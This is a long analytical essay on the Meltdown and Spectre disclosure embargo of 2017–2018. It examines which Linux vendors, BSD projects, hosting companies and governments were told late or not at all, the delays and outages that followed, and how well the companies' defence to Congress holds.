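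The embargo would have lasted 222 days. The complexity of the flaws slowed the work, but so did secrecy among the insiders. Robinson said the chip makers didn't like sharing information with one another, and for months each software company dealt with them separately. Work on mitigations didn't include browsers until late October, nearly five months in, when Microsoft told the others that it had built a browser attack. If Google had kept to its 30 August deadline, browser makers would have had nothing ready, but a larger group might have thought of browsers sooner.

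In early November the chip makers, the researchers and a few vendors, including Google and Microsoft, met in person. Lawyers first had to agree on terms to protect each company's proprietary information. At the meeting Turner explained retpoline to Google's competitors. Eric Doerr, who ran Microsoft's security response centre, called the meeting a turning point and said collaboration went up by "an order of magnitude". Linton said that until then "we were all afraid to talk to one another".

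### Linux vendors kept apart

The Linux vendors waited about seven weeks longer for the same freedom. Intel had assigned a separate team to each of them and, by Gleixner's account, they couldn't talk to each other. Kroah-Hartman said Intel had "siloed" SUSE, Red Hat and Canonical.

This made little technical sense, because all three companies sell versions of the same kernel. Kroah-Hartman explained that when someone reports an ordinary flaw, the kernel's security team brings in the right developers and agrees on a fix with the distributions. This time the vendors worked alone and came up with different solutions. Andy Lutomirski, another kernel developer, wrote in *Handling of embargoed security issues* (2018) that one could count on one hand the upstream developers outside Intel who had heard in good time, and that they had no channel to the people working on the distributions. Kroah-Hartman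 said that he and others "yelled" at Intel and pleaded with it until it let them talk in the last week of December.

By then there were three sets of Linux patches for Spectre, which Gleixner described in his slides as "All broken". Developers couldn't settle which approach was right because they didn't know enough about how Intel's processors behaved. At one point Gleixner sent a list of questions and demanded that Intel answer each with yes or no. Ten days after the flaws became public, he was still complaining of missing documentation and of getting "12 different opinions when asking 8 people". *The effect of Meltdown and Spectre in our communities* (Edge, 2018) reports that Jonathan Corbet, the editor of LWN, told a conference panel that some of the Spectre patches didn't fix what they were supposed to.

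According to Ubuntu's log, Canonical released kernels with the Meltdown fix on 9 January, as planned, but kernels with Spectre fixes only on 22 January. Kernels built with retpoline followed a month later. At the end of the year, Gleixner (2018) wrote in *Taking a break* that the Spectre mitigations had missed the mainline kernel's deadline and "caused havoc in distros". Kosina (2018), a SUSE developer, wrote in *Handling of embargoed security issues* that the fixes had reached the distributions in time, but that almost everybody involved had suffered lasting personal and business harm. However, his assessment also covered a later flaw, and for Spectre, Ubuntu's dates support Gleixner.

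### Meltdown's fix and its cover story

Kernel developers wrote the Meltdown fix mostly in public, and it turned out much better. It began as KAISER, a set of patches that kept the kernel's memory out of each program's memory map. Their stated purpose was to protect address randomisation, a defence that loads the kernel at an unpredictable location so that attackers can't locate its code and data. That defence did need protecting, and the same change also blocked Meltdown.

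Developers posted the patches in October, cleaned them up in November and gradually merged them in December under a new name, kernel page-table isolation (KPTI). Anyone who followed the kernel's mailing list could find mistakes in them without knowing about Meltdown. Gleixner thought the patches were in fairly good shape when the embargo ended, at least in the mainline kernel. Developers couldn't work on Spectre in public in the same way because, as Cook explained to the panel, the words "speculative execution" would have given the secret away.

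Intel's separation of the vendors accounts for only part of the difference. Spectre was also harder to fix, and the x86 maintainers had ten weeks' notice of Meltdown but only 13 days' notice of Spectre. Companies with much more time also shipped bad updates. Manion lists a Meltdown update for Windows 7 that let any user read the kernel's memory and take complete control of the computer. Intel's microcode made some machines unstable, and Ubuntu withdrew it at Intel's request 11 days after releasing it.

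Still, the separation explains why one kernel had three competing sets of patches, and why their developers couldn't catch one another's mistakes in time. When another serious processor flaw came up later in 2018, Intel let everyone involved talk to one another. Gleixner (2018), in *Handling of embargoed security issues*, called that effort "halfways workable", compared with "the whole Meltdown/Spectre mess". But the developers had also had some practice by then, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the separation either.

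### How the secret came out

Other researchers found the flaws independently during the embargo. Michael Schwarz and three colleagues at Graz University of Technology finished a working attack on Sunday 3 December and emailed Intel at once, according to The Verge's *Keeping Spectre Secret* (2018). Intel took nine days to reply, and they then learned that it already knew. Horn credits ten outside researchers, including Schwarz, with reporting the flaws before publication. They all kept the flaws secret, but nobody can say whether less scrupulous people had also found them.

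The public clues came mostly from the fixes. In November the researcher Alex Ionescu noticed that a test version of Windows separated kernel memory in the same way as the new Linux patches. The Linux patches slowed the system down, and Linus Torvalds accepted them without objecting, though he usually resists such changes. Cook recalled the reaction as "Wow, Linus is happy with this, something is terribly wrong". A blog post by the programmer Willison (2018) quoted another observer, who thought the work looked like "a security patch being readied under pressure from a deadline".

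People could tell from KPTI where to look, but not what the flaw was. According to Microsoft's letter to Congress, an AMD engineer gave a large hint about a week before disclosure by mentioning "speculative references" in a comment to a public discussion group. On 2 January, The Register, a technology news site, published a story. The next day somebody demonstrated an attack, and the companies disclosed the flaws instead of waiting until 9 January as planned. That evening Machek (2018), in *KAISER, fun with the CPUs*, guessed that half the readers of the kernel mailing list already knew.

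The embargo therefore ended six days early. Gleixner gives five days in his slides but six in his 2018 message. Edge, reporting from a conference in Sydney, dates the end to 4 January, probably because it was already the 4th in Australia. In its letter, Intel called the early publication a leak, which suggests that an insider talked. The AMD comment might count as a leak, but the first clues were patches and test releases that the insiders had published.

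Members of the LWN panel disagreed about whether so much secrecy had been justified. Andrew Huang, a hardware engineer, argued that intelligence agencies had probably learned of the flaws at the same time as the insiders, by monitoring their communications, so developers would have done better to work in the open. Cook thought the embargo had been fairly successful and that the real failure was in the choice of whom to notify. He pointed out that if the news had broken in July, everyone would have waited months for any fix.

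Gleixner wrote that the lost six days made no difference. That's plausible for Spectre, whose patches needed far more than another week. But the lost days did affect Ubuntu's users, because Canonical had planned to release its Meltdown kernels on 9 January and had only test versions before then. The public work on KPTI had improved the Meltdown fix, but it also helped leave these users without the fix for six days after the flaw became public. They waited 19 days for the Spectre fixes, which developers had kept secret.

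## Meltdown and Spectre: the projects and operators told late or never

Canonical had 55 days to prepare its fixes. FreeBSD, a free operating system descended from Unix, had about 11, and most other outsiders had none. The table shows how long their users waited for protection. Its dates come from notices by FreeBSD (2018), OpenBSD and two companies that rent out virtual machines, Linode (2018) and DigitalOcean. The dates for DragonFly BSD, an offshoot of FreeBSD, come from *Intel Meltdown bug mitigation in master* by its founder, Dillon (2018), and a follow-up message, *Meltdown and Spectre information update* (2018). Debian's dates come from DigitalOcean's log of which distributions had patches.

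| Outsider | When it learned | Meltdown fix | Spectre fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD | Late December | 14 March | 14 March, second form only |
| OpenBSD | At publication | 1 March | Not in that fix |
| DragonFly BSD | At publication | 5 January, development version only | None by 6 January |
| Debian | At publication | By 9 January | None by 2 February |
| Linode | At publication | Reboots scheduled until 18 January | None by 8 February |
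| DigitalOcean | 1–3 January | 17 April | 17 April |

### FreeBSD's eleven days

Edge reported that Benno Rice, a member of FreeBSD's core team, said on a panel at the linux.conf.au conference in Sydney in January 2018 that the BSD world had learned of the flaws around Christmas, about 11 days before the embargo broke. *Response to Meltdown and Spectre*, by FreeBSD's security officer, Tetlow (2018), describes a briefing under a non-disclosure agreement, with publication set for 9 January.

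Eleven days would have been plenty of time to fix Heartbleed, but Meltdown forced FreeBSD to change how its kernel and programs share memory. On 8 January Tetlow expected developers to finish the main patch that week and test it into the next, so FreeBSD would have missed even the original date. Fixes for Spectre were further off, as his team hadn't yet worked out where the kernel was vulnerable to the first form. It hoped to use retpoline against the second, but the supported releases relied on older versions of the LLVM compiler, and Tetlow wasn't sure anyone would add retpoline to those.

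The FreeBSD Foundation (2018) reported that the fixes were still in testing at the end of January. Two of its co-op students had joined the emergency work. One wrote the patch that controls whether the Meltdown fix is on by default, and the other measured how much the fixes slowed machines down. The fixes reached released versions of FreeBSD 70 days after the flaws became public, and FreeBSD's advisory warned that the update did not protect 32-bit x86 systems.

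Rice saw no "malice or nastiness" in the late notice. He thought the hardware vendors had left people out because they were so worried about a leak. But FreeBSD signed the agreement when it was finally offered, and only its own developers could fix its kernel. Its smaller number of users is a fair reason to warn Microsoft first, but not to leave FreeBSD until Christmas when the fix would take weeks. Rice also said that community projects lack the direct vendor relationships that might bring early notice of hardware flaws. If that is why FreeBSD was told late, it was favouritism, even if nobody meant any harm.

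### OpenBSD's record and DragonFly's quick fix

OpenBSD's Theo de Raadt criticised the embargo in an interview with iTWire, an Australian technology news site. He called the process "selective disclosure" and said that "everyone below Tier-1 has just gotten screwed", meaning everyone but the biggest companies. His criticism has circulated mostly in reposts, such as Slashdot's *OpenBSD's De Raadt Pans 'Incredibly Bad' Disclsoure of Intel CPU Bug*, which quotes the interview. Digital Journal's *In rare show of unity, cloud firms team up to patch Meltdown* presented it as an attack on Google, but he had blamed both Intel and Google.

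OpenBSD's developers started from scratch in January. Slashdot's *OpenBSD Releases Meltdown Patch* quotes The Register's description of their fix, in which the processor runs a small piece of "trampoline" code whenever a program calls the kernel. The code switches to the kernel's memory map and stack, then switches back on return. OpenBSD released the fix for its current version 57 days after publication, 13 days sooner than FreeBSD, which had been given 11 days' notice. FreeBSD's update also covered one form of Spectre, so the two jobs weren't equal, but the notice evidently made little difference.

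OpenBSD's embargo record is a better reason for leaving it out than its size, and that record is worse than isopenbsdsecu.re describes. According to a Qualys message that Openwall archived in June 2017, OpenBSD accepted the original Stack Clash embargo date of 30 May, then published its patches more than a week early. Qualys asked why, and OpenBSD replied without explaining. Qualys then asked publicly whether OpenBSD would respect the next embargo. Intel also learned of Meltdown in June 2017.

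Anyone at Intel who read this had grounds to warn OpenBSD late. But a late warning meant as a precaution would still have left some time for such a large repair, and OpenBSD had none. OpenBSD's record also doesn't explain why DragonFly BSD, which played no part in these disputes, heard nothing either. It remains unclear whether favouritism explains OpenBSD's treatment, because Intel might also have made a company with the same history wait, though probably not until the day of publication. Later in 2018, OpenBSD developers said in slides that they had asked to join embargoes and had no reply.

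DragonFly was the fastest of the three. Dillon's *Intel user/kernel separation MMU bug fix part 1/3* (2018), the first part of his Meltdown fix, is dated 3 January, and he published it two days later. In *Intel vulnerability discussion*, a thread on a New York BSD mailing list, Sherrill (2018) argued that if the fix took 48 hours, DragonFly could have had it "5 months and 29 days sooner" without the embargo.

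He had a point, but the fix was not quite that quick. Dillon's code went into the development version, and on 6 January he didn't yet know whether he could add it to the stable one. It also slowed machines down. He measured system calls, the requests a program makes to the kernel, at about 350 nanoseconds instead of 100, and Phoronix's *DragonFlyBSD's Meltdown Fix Causing More Slowdowns Than Linux* found that it slowed more kinds of work than Linux's fix did. Linux's patches had been public since October, so Dillon had a model that nobody had in July. He considered the available defences against Spectre a "HUGE messy hack".

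Sherrill's other argument is harder to answer. He wrote that even if BSD systems are 1% of the market, the flaw affects almost all BSD users, and notifying the projects is little work. Intel may not have thought of DragonFly because it has so few users. If so, leaving it out was an oversight, but an organiser that thinks only of its customers will keep making the same one.

### Debian and Oracle

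Greg Kroah-Hartman complained in August 2018 that Debian "was not allowed to be part of the disclosure", eWeek reported. He said most of the world ran either Debian or its own kernel, and so was caught unprepared. His claim doesn't give Debian's share separately, but both groups depended on people outside the companies Intel had briefed.

Debian's users got Meltdown fixes about as soon as Ubuntu's users did. DigitalOcean listed a fix for Debian 9 by 9 January, the day Canonical released Ubuntu's, and fixes for Debian 7 and 8 by 12 January. Kernel developers had written the Linux patches in public, so a distribution could use them without advance warning of the flaw.

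Spectre was different because developers had worked on its patches in secret. On 2 February DigitalOcean knew of only two distributions with kernel updates for the first form of Spectre, Ubuntu and CentOS, a free rebuild of Red Hat Enterprise Linux. Debian's users therefore waited at least 11 days longer than Ubuntu's. For the second form, the European hosting company Exoscale could offer working protection only to customers running CentOS or Windows 2016, according to its *Update on Spectre and Meltdown mitigations*. Ubuntu, CentOS and Windows 2016 all came, directly or through a rebuild, from companies inside the embargo.

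Debian's exclusion is the clearest case of favouritism among the outsiders. Its developers patch the same kernel as those at Red Hat, SUSE and Canonical, and its security staff already received embargoed reports through the distros list. Debian had many users, but no company with which Intel could sign an agreement. If Kroah-Hartman is right that Debian "was not allowed" in, somebody had considered including it and refused.

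The Sydney panel couldn't agree on why the usual channels hadn't been used. Jonathan Corbet said the free-software community's disclosure process worked reasonably well, and that it was unclear why it hadn't been followed. Kees Cook replied that the process was for software flaws and that hardware flaws were much rarer. Rice thought disclosure should work the same way for both. Corbet agreed that the repairs had to be made in software anyway.

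Oracle is a very large company that sells its own version of Linux, yet Kroah-Hartman said Intel never told it about the flaws. If so, size and money didn't guarantee a warning. He gave no reason, and without one, or a date for Oracle's fixes, it's impossible to tell whether Intel overlooked the company or deliberately excluded it.

### Hosting companies without a warning

Hosting companies mostly install other people's fixes, so they fall in Manion's third ring, which has no clear boundary. They also had the most work to do quickly, because their customers share machines with strangers.

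DigitalOcean heard about a possible flaw only in the week it became public. On 3 January it complained that Intel's "strict embargo" had kept it from working out what its customers faced. A day later it concluded that KVM, the software that ran its virtual machines, protected its own computers from Meltdown, although customers still had to update their kernels. Linode also used KVM but rebooted its machines against Meltdown in January, while DigitalOcean chose to wait for a lasting fix. Waiting spared it the faulty microcode that Intel had to withdraw, but it didn't start rebooting until 5 February and finished the last of 12 data centres on 17 April, 104 days after the flaw became public.

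Linode acted sooner, which left its customers little time to prepare. The company aimed to give them 24 hours' notice and allowed two hours for each reboot. In the comments under Linode's log, a customer with nine servers described losing three at once. One of the three handled DNS, the system that directs visitors to a site, and the short notice had left no time to switch to a backup. The outage lasted less than 15 minutes. "As you would have appreciated advance notice, so too would we," the customer wrote. Another customer found that Linode had scheduled two thirds of a cluster for the same window.

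Divio, which hosts websites built with the Django framework, rented its machines from larger cloud companies and had to wait for both its cloud provider and its operating system to be fixed. Katie McLaughlin told the Sydney panel that the disclosure had blindsided her company. Divio switched off many functions, made its customers' sites read-only, and moved some services to Amazon regions that already had fixed kernels. "No one died," she said, but she doubted the approach would work for larger providers or for systems that people's lives depend on. Three weeks later Divio wasn't fully back to normal, and its operating system still lacked some of the fixes.

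One small host, the Swiss company cloudscale.ch, moved fairly quickly. It had fixed all its computers against Meltdown by 10 January and against Spectre by 26 February, according to its *Update regarding "Meltdown" and "Spectre"* (2018). By comparison, Amazon said on 3 January that it had already protected all but a small single-digit percentage of its EC2 cloud, Fortune reported.

### The shared Slack channel

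The smaller providers began by pooling what they knew. TechCrunch first reported this, and DatacenterDynamics repeated its account. Edouard Bonlieu, a marketing executive at the French host Scaleway, contacted two other providers, Packet and OVH, about sharing information. They set up a Slack channel, whose first members also included DigitalOcean, Linode and Vultr. Linode's log shows that the channel existed by 4 January, and Linode gave the reason for it as "incomplete information provided by hardware manufacturers".

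Within days staff from Amazon's cloud, Red Hat and Ubuntu had joined the channel, which now included both people who had been under the embargo and people it had shut out. Nathan Goulding of Packet told TechCrunch that the channel had cut short "a painfully slow game of telephone". Ars Technica later counted more than 25 second-tier providers, according to Digital Journal's summary of its story. Linode's director of operations told Ars that the links people posted there had been "absolutely critical" to planning. Some members also intended to press Intel for a frank discussion of how it had handled the disclosure.

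In June 2018, when another processor flaw became public, Velvindron (2018), in *Datacenters in our region & CPU security flaws*, asked African network operators whether they needed a similar group. One local data centre operator complained that its vendors told it little even though it paid for support.

The channel brought together direct competitors in about a day, so it is hard to argue that nobody could have reached them. This doesn't show that they would have kept a secret, since the flaws were public by then. Rice blamed the poor notification on fear of leaks, while Cook thought notification had failed and secrecy had largely worked. These views are compatible, because telling fewer people is one way to keep a secret. How much secrecy Intel gained by leaving out the small hosts depends on how likely each was to leak. At CERT/CC's illustrative rate of one leak per 1,000 parties, telling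 25 more would have added at most 2.5 percentage points to the risk of a leak. If each had a 1% chance of leaking, telling them would have added up to 22 points.

If Intel feared the higher figure, it had a reason to keep small hosts out for months, but that reason was much weaker in the last two weeks of December, when kernel developers were merging the Meltdown fix in public. Two weeks' notice would also have been useful, since between 4 and 18 January Linode planned and scheduled all its Meltdown reboots.

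Intel responded that the news broke before it could brief everyone it had planned to, according to The Register's *Intel alerted Chinese cloud giants 'before US govt' about CPU bugs* (2018). It didn't name the companies it had yet to brief. If small hosts were among them, they would have had less than a week before 9 January, enough time to draft an announcement but not to reboot thousands of machines.

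Warning Amazon first doesn't prove favouritism, because Amazon had far more customers to protect than DigitalOcean or Linode, and a list based on users at risk would also have put it first. Tech Wire Asia's *Spectre & Meltdown highlight tech industry's disparities* asserted that Intel had chosen by "chip-buying power, not chip use", but gave no evidence that distinguishes the two. Intel told The Wall Street Journal only that it had worked with "key" computer makers and cloud companies, according to the syndicated story, Fox Business' *Intel warned Chinese companies of chip flaw before U.S. Government*. A small host couldn't check whether it counted as "key". Jessie Frazelle, who worked at Microsoft, one of the companies warned early, told the panel that there was an "exclusive club" and that nobody could tell where its boundaries were. Giving the largest clouds months of priority is defensible,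 but telling the others nothing probably isn't, unless Intel would have treated an equally small company it favoured the same way.

### What the outsiders lost

Longer exposure is the harm with the clearest dates, but it is also the hardest to link to actual damage. Security researchers told The Wall Street Journal that they had no evidence of anyone misusing the early information. Corbet mentioned rumours that somebody had offered the flaws for sale before disclosure, but he didn't claim to know whether they were true. Techdirt's *NSA Denies Prior Knowledge Of Meltdown, Spectre Exploits* quotes Rob Joyce, the White House's cybersecurity coordinator, as saying that the National Security Agency had neither known of the flaw nor exploited it. An expert quoted in Communications of the ACM said "we have no idea" whether the agency or any other country had used it.

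After publication there were at least signs of interest in the flaws. The Hacker News reported on 1 February 2018, in a post reproduced by Tech Wire Asia, that researchers had detected 139 malware samples related to them. This is weak evidence of attacks, because anyone could have produced such a sample by copying or altering the demonstration code that researchers had published. The number of samples also does not show how many victims there were, if any.

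FreeBSD's users were certainly at risk for 70 days, but nobody can say whether any of them were harmed. Better records might not answer that question, because the trace in the cache soon disappears as other programs run, and an investigator would find little weeks later.

The risk also depended on whether customers shared a machine. One Australian provider urged customers on shared clouds to patch at once, but 95% of its customers on dedicated platforms agreed to wait until the patches were more stable, according to techpartner.news' *How Aussie cloud providers battled Spectre and Meltdown*. A server that runs one owner's website gives an attacker few chances to run code alongside secret data. Waiting was therefore sensible for these customers, whether or not their provider had known about the flaws in December.

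The evidence of emergency work and outages is much firmer, though the embargo didn't cause all of it. Even a provider with six months' notice had to reboot machines, and the Meltdown fix slowed some of them. DatacenterDynamics reported that Epic Games blamed the update for login trouble in Fortnite and published a chart of processor use jumping on a patched server. An earlier warning to Epic's cloud provider wouldn't have reduced the slowdown from the patch. Late notice was to blame for the haste: reboots at a day's warning, Divio's frozen websites, and engineers testing patches while attackers could read about the flaws.

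The large cloud providers could advertise their preparation. Google titled its account "Protecting our Google Cloud customers from new vulnerabilities without impacting performance". Bryan Cantrill, chief technology officer of Joyent, a smaller cloud provider owned by Samsung, told The Wall Street Journal that "other folks had a six-month head start". Google had about that long, and Amazon, which learned of the flaws in August, had slightly less. Corbet said he would hate to see only the largest providers get such warnings, because the others would be at a competitive disadvantage.

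It is unclear how much business anyone lost because of this. In Linode's comments, a customer of four years threatened to leave, and another had already moved some servers to DigitalOcean because of the reboots. Another commenter pointed out that DigitalOcean hadn't done its reboots yet.

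## The companies' defence to Congress and how well it holds

On 24 January 2018, three weeks after Meltdown and Spectre became public, four leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee wrote to the heads of Apple, Amazon, AMD, Arm, Google, Intel and Microsoft. They asked why the companies had kept the flaws secret and why they had left out other affected sectors, such as health care, manufacturing and energy, according to Nextgov's *House panel probes Meltdown, Spectre embargo* (2018). The lawmakers acknowledged that the decision involved "challenging trade-offs between disclosure and secrecy", according to The Hill's *House Energy and Commerce demands answers on Spectre and Meltdown cyber flaws*.

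The letter's nine questions covered who had proposed the embargo, when each company told US-CERT (the government team that issued public security warnings) and CERT/CC, and whether anyone had analysed how the embargo might affect critical infrastructure or other technology companies.

The committee published the replies on 22 February. SecurityWeek reported that all seven companies defended the embargo as standard practice, but they said less about who was responsible for the list. Google said it had left the chip makers to decide whether to tell governments. AMD pointed out that US guidance made reporting voluntary, SC Media reported. Amazon described its work on fixes for Linux and the Xen hypervisor, according to Silicon Republic. Intel, which had decided which of its customers to tell, argued in detail for a short list.

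### Intel's argument

Intel's reasoning comes down to three premises:

- Only companies that could help build or deploy mitigations needed early notice.
- Telling more companies would not have sped up the mitigations.
- Each additional party would have made a leak more likely.

If all three claims are true, a longer list would have added risk without any benefit. The defence depends mostly on the claim about speed. If more notice would have helped some of the outsiders, Intel had to compare that benefit with the added risk of a leak, and its letter contains no such comparison.

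### Who could help

Intel wrote that before the news broke, it told only companies "who could assist Intel in enhancing the security of technology users". That criterion is sensible, but several parties that Intel left out or told very late also met it. FreeBSD, OpenBSD and DragonFly BSD write their own kernels, so nobody else could repair them. Intel also said that it mostly sells components and depends on its customers to get updates to end users. DigitalOcean and Linode get updates to their customers just as Amazon does.

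The letter's wording suggests that the gap may have arisen because Intel considered only its customers when deciding who could help. It described the companies it told as "certain customers, including manufacturers of computers and providers of cloud services". A volunteer project isn't a customer in this sense, and a small host may buy its servers from another company. FreeBSD's late briefing was an exception, but it doesn't rule out this explanation.

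Google's criteria were more precise. Matt Linton told the conference panel covered by TechTarget that Google tries to use "objective criteria". For these flaws, the criteria included people who maintained operating systems or virtualisation software, designed chips, or wrote kernel drivers that interacted with speculative execution. The BSD projects and the Linux kernel's x86 maintainers clearly qualified. Linton thought the chip makers had chosen the right parties "for the most part", though he had pushed them to include others.

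### Arm's two tiers

Arm also told some partners long before others, but it had a better reason. Its "implementation partners" license processor designs that Arm has completed and manufacture the chips. Its "architecture partners" license only the specification and design their own processors to match it.

Arm learned of the flaws on 1 June 2017. It told its architecture partners within 10 days, but its implementation partners only in January 2018. Kim, Arm's chief marketing officer, told the Senate that Arm didn't know the details of the architecture partners' processors, so each partner had to check whether its own chips were vulnerable. Arm could examine its own designs, so the implementation partners "would not need to create their own mitigations".

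The implementation partners waited about seven months longer, but this looks like justified selection. Arm divided its partners by who had to do the engineering, so a small architecture partner would hear as early as a large one. Licence type is a commercial matter, but here it coincided with a technical difference. Kim didn't name the partners, so outsiders can't check whether Arm followed the rule in every case.

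The rule did leave out deployment. A manufacturer that doesn't have to write a mitigation still needs time to test it and pass it on. When researchers found a fourth variant in 2018, Arm told the affected implementation partners about a month before publication so they could have mitigations in place. Intel could have staged its warnings in the same way, telling kernel developers when the engineering began and small hosting companies when there was a mitigation to install.

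### Would more notice have meant faster fixes?

For the BSD projects, Intel's claim about speed is hard to believe, because developers can't start fixing a flaw they don't know about. OpenBSD released its Meltdown fix 57 days after publication. At that pace, the fix would have been ready on 3 January if work had started on 7 November. FreeBSD took about 81 days from its briefing, so it would have needed to start in mid-October to meet the same date. Both might have worked more slowly without the documentation and Linux code that became public in January, but Intel had known about the flaws since June.

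The Linux vendors' experience also counts against the claim. Christopher Robinson, of Red Hat, told the same panel that he had to be "very vocal" to get other commercial Linux companies involved, "because these folks helped us develop the fixes". Keeping the teams apart was only one cause of their broken Spectre patches, but adding people improved the work in this case.

Microsoft made a similar point in its reply to the House, which *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (Tyzenhaus, 2018), a set of slides for CERT/CC, quotes. In a simple case, the vulnerability's owner can talk to each vendor separately, an arrangement called hub-and-spoke. Microsoft wrote that in a complicated case such as Meltdown and Spectre, the affected companies may need a "shared bus", where they talk directly to one another in calls, meetings and private mailing lists. The Linux vendors had no such direct channel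 until the last week of December.

Intel's case is stronger for organisations that only install fixes. A hospital could not have written microcode, and it had nothing to install until the mitigations existed. Intel argued that warning infrastructure operators would not have helped develop mitigations any faster, which is probably true. But operators also need time to test them. Manion advised that industrial control and other safety-critical systems should not install the updates "without significant testing".

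The House had asked Intel whether it had analysed the embargo's possible effect on sectors such as health care and energy. *Intel didn't tell US govt about Meltdown, Spectre until they went public* (Nellis, 2018), a Reuters story, reported that Intel had done no such analysis. In its letter, Intel didn't answer yes or no. It wrote that it had analysed the flaws themselves in June and July 2017, and that most industrial control systems were probably at low risk because, for example, they have no network connection or can't run downloaded software. That may be right for a water pump's controller, but it leaves out the ordinary computers in a hospital or an energy company's offices.

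Intel also wrote that the flaws could not be exploited remotely, because an attack needs untrusted code running on the machine. This is accurate only in a narrow sense, since a malicious web page can supply the code, as Microsoft had shown the other insiders in October.

Intel said that when the news broke, "significant mitigations were already available and in place". They were largely in place at Amazon, Google and Microsoft. But Ubuntu's users had only test versions of the Meltdown fix, and Fox Business reported that Rackspace, a hosting company, still had several teams working on a fix in late January.

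Two committee chairmen, Senator John Thune and Representative Greg Walden, addressed this kind of wording in a July letter to CERT/CC. They wrote that late notice to companies that must test patches extensively can "significantly increase the risks", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *House and Senate Leaders Request Follow Up on Spectre and Meltdown Vulnerabilities* (2018). They also pointed out that an available patch protects nobody until someone installs it.

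CERT/CC agreed with the distinction, but replied that telling all affected parties privately was impractical, so most of them have to learn of a flaw from the public announcement. That justifies not warning every hospital, but it is a poor reason for Intel to leave out a few operating system projects and a few dozen hosting companies, each responsible for many other people's machines.

### How often wider circles leak

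Intel was right that each additional party brings some risk. Eric Doerr, of Microsoft, said the same on the panel, and found it "honestly shocking" that the secret had lasted so long with thousands of people across the industry working on it. That so many people already knew weakens the case against telling a few more. The clues that ended the embargo also came from organisations that any workable list would have included.

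Inviting the BSD projects carried a risk, because their developers usually publish code as they write it. But the Linux developers had the same problem, and for Meltdown they got around it by stating another purpose for their public patches.

The best evidence on leak rates is still CERT/CC's record of a few known leaks in tens of thousands of cases. Even 20 leaks in 20,000 cases would be one per 1,000, and the rate per party would be lower, because some cases involve many parties. At that rate, warning 25 more hosting companies would have added little risk. Manion also knew of no leaks by US-CERT, by its counterpart for industrial systems, or by the government centre to which both belonged.

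Manion may have missed some leaks, and he worked for a coordinator, so he had some interest in defending wider notice. Still, he gave the committee a record, while Intel's letter contains no estimate of how likely a leak was.

A suspected leak in 2025 is a reason for caution. Microsoft's Active Protections Program gives security vendors details of flaws before patches come out, so their products can detect attacks. In July 2025, Bloomberg reported that Microsoft was investigating whether a leak from the programme had helped Chinese hackers attack its SharePoint server software. The following month, Microsoft restricted what some Chinese members received. Either a leak or independent discovery would explain how the attackers moved so early. Even a confirmed leak would be only one incident in a programme that had run for many years, so it would be better evidence of how much damage a leak can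 do than of how often leaks happen.

### Governments and Chinese customers

US-CERT and CERT/CC learned of the flaws on 3 January, when the public did. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Complex Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities* (2018), the official page for its hearing of 11 July, records that senators had written to 12 organisations about the flaws. According to MeriTalk, Thune told the hearing that only IBM had reported contacting the US government before publication.

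Intel again explained that the news broke before its planned briefings. Those briefings would have given governments less than a week's notice after seven months of work. Nellis gave a different reason, reporting that Intel hadn't told officials because there was no sign that anyone had exploited the flaws. In the letter, though, Intel used that point to answer the questions about infrastructure and other companies. The point is weak in any case because Arm, as Kim acknowledged, had no way to detect such attacks.

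US-CERT couldn't have fixed a processor, but many organisations turn to it for advice. At first it linked to an advisory that said only replacing the chip would fully remove the flaws. It later told people to install patches. The first advice had some technical basis, since Manion also thought most of the flaws needed new hardware for a complete fix. But it was nearly useless to anyone deciding what to do that week, because Intel was promising redesigned chips only for later in the year. A few days' notice would probably have been enough for US-CERT to prepare better guidance.

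Senators were especially angry that Chinese companies had heard first. That claim comes from a Wall Street Journal story by Robert McMillan and Liza Lin, which Fox Business republished. The evidence differs from company to company. Lenovo's spokeswoman said the company had worked on the flaws before 3 January and that a non-disclosure agreement covered Intel's information. For Alibaba, the story relied on one unnamed person familiar with the company, and Alibaba's spokeswoman declined to say when it had learned of the flaws. Thune later said his committee had confirmed that Huawei knew before publication, according to CyberScoop's *Senators question vulnerability disclosure process after Spectre and Meltdown stumbles*. The letters the Senate Commerce Committee (2018) sent in February also mention "a handful of Chinese customers", but they cite the Journal, so they aren't independent confirmation.

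The Journal gave no dates for these warnings. The Register described a leaked Intel memo suggesting that Intel warned one unnamed group of computer makers on 29 November. If Lenovo was in that group, it had five weeks' notice.

Telling Lenovo fit Intel's criterion, because Lenovo had to get updates to the owners of its computers. Thune himself acknowledged that Huawei's involvement was "perhaps necessary". The security objection is that the Chinese government might have learned of the flaws through these companies. Jake Williams, a former US National Security Agency (NSA) employee, told the Journal this was a "near certainty" because Chinese authorities routinely monitor such communications. Williams was making an inference, and the Journal reported no evidence of misuse.

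The US government isn't neutral either, since the NSA sometimes keeps flaws secret to use them for spying, as Nextgov noted. The White House denied that it had known about Meltdown and Spectre. Manion said that vendors cite fairness as a reason not to warn governments, because a government may be both a customer and a regulator, and a vendor that tells one has to decide which others to tell. Microsoft already had a programme that gave qualifying governments five days' notice of vulnerability disclosures, but Meltdown and Spectre came out six days early, so that notice would have come a day too late.

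### CERT/CC's verdict

Intel declined to testify at the Senate hearing, and Kim was the only witness from a company. Nobody from the BSD projects, the Linux distributions or the small hosting companies was on the witness list. The fullest assessment of the embargo therefore came from Manion, whose centre had also received no advance warning.

He called the process "reasonably successful", noting that competing chip makers had cooperated and that large software and service providers had protected many users at once. He said the companies had followed current practice, but that practice was "arguably tuned too far in favor of attempting to prevent premature public disclosure". CERT/CC would normally notify a wider group of vendors and other parties, and it accepts that this makes a leak more likely. He said the companies could have done the same without changing existing practice. He added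 that they could also have reduced the surprise by telling the US government, and possibly other governments, sooner.

Manion didn't think the short list had caused a disaster. He said the publicity had arguably exceeded the risk, and that individual users might gain little security from the updates. He stressed instead that the surprise announcement had distracted many organisations, which spent considerable effort trying to understand the flaws when they may have had more urgent security problems.

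His testimony undercuts Intel's appeal to best practice. Intel had cited CERT/CC's disclosure guide, yet CERT/CC would have told more people. Intel had also cited the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates how severe a flaw is but doesn't cover whom to warn. It didn't cite the guidelines for disclosure among many parties that FIRST, an association of incident response teams, had published in June 2017, the month Intel learned of the flaws. The general guidance leaves the choice of parties to whoever runs the embargo, so Intel could follow it and still choose badly.

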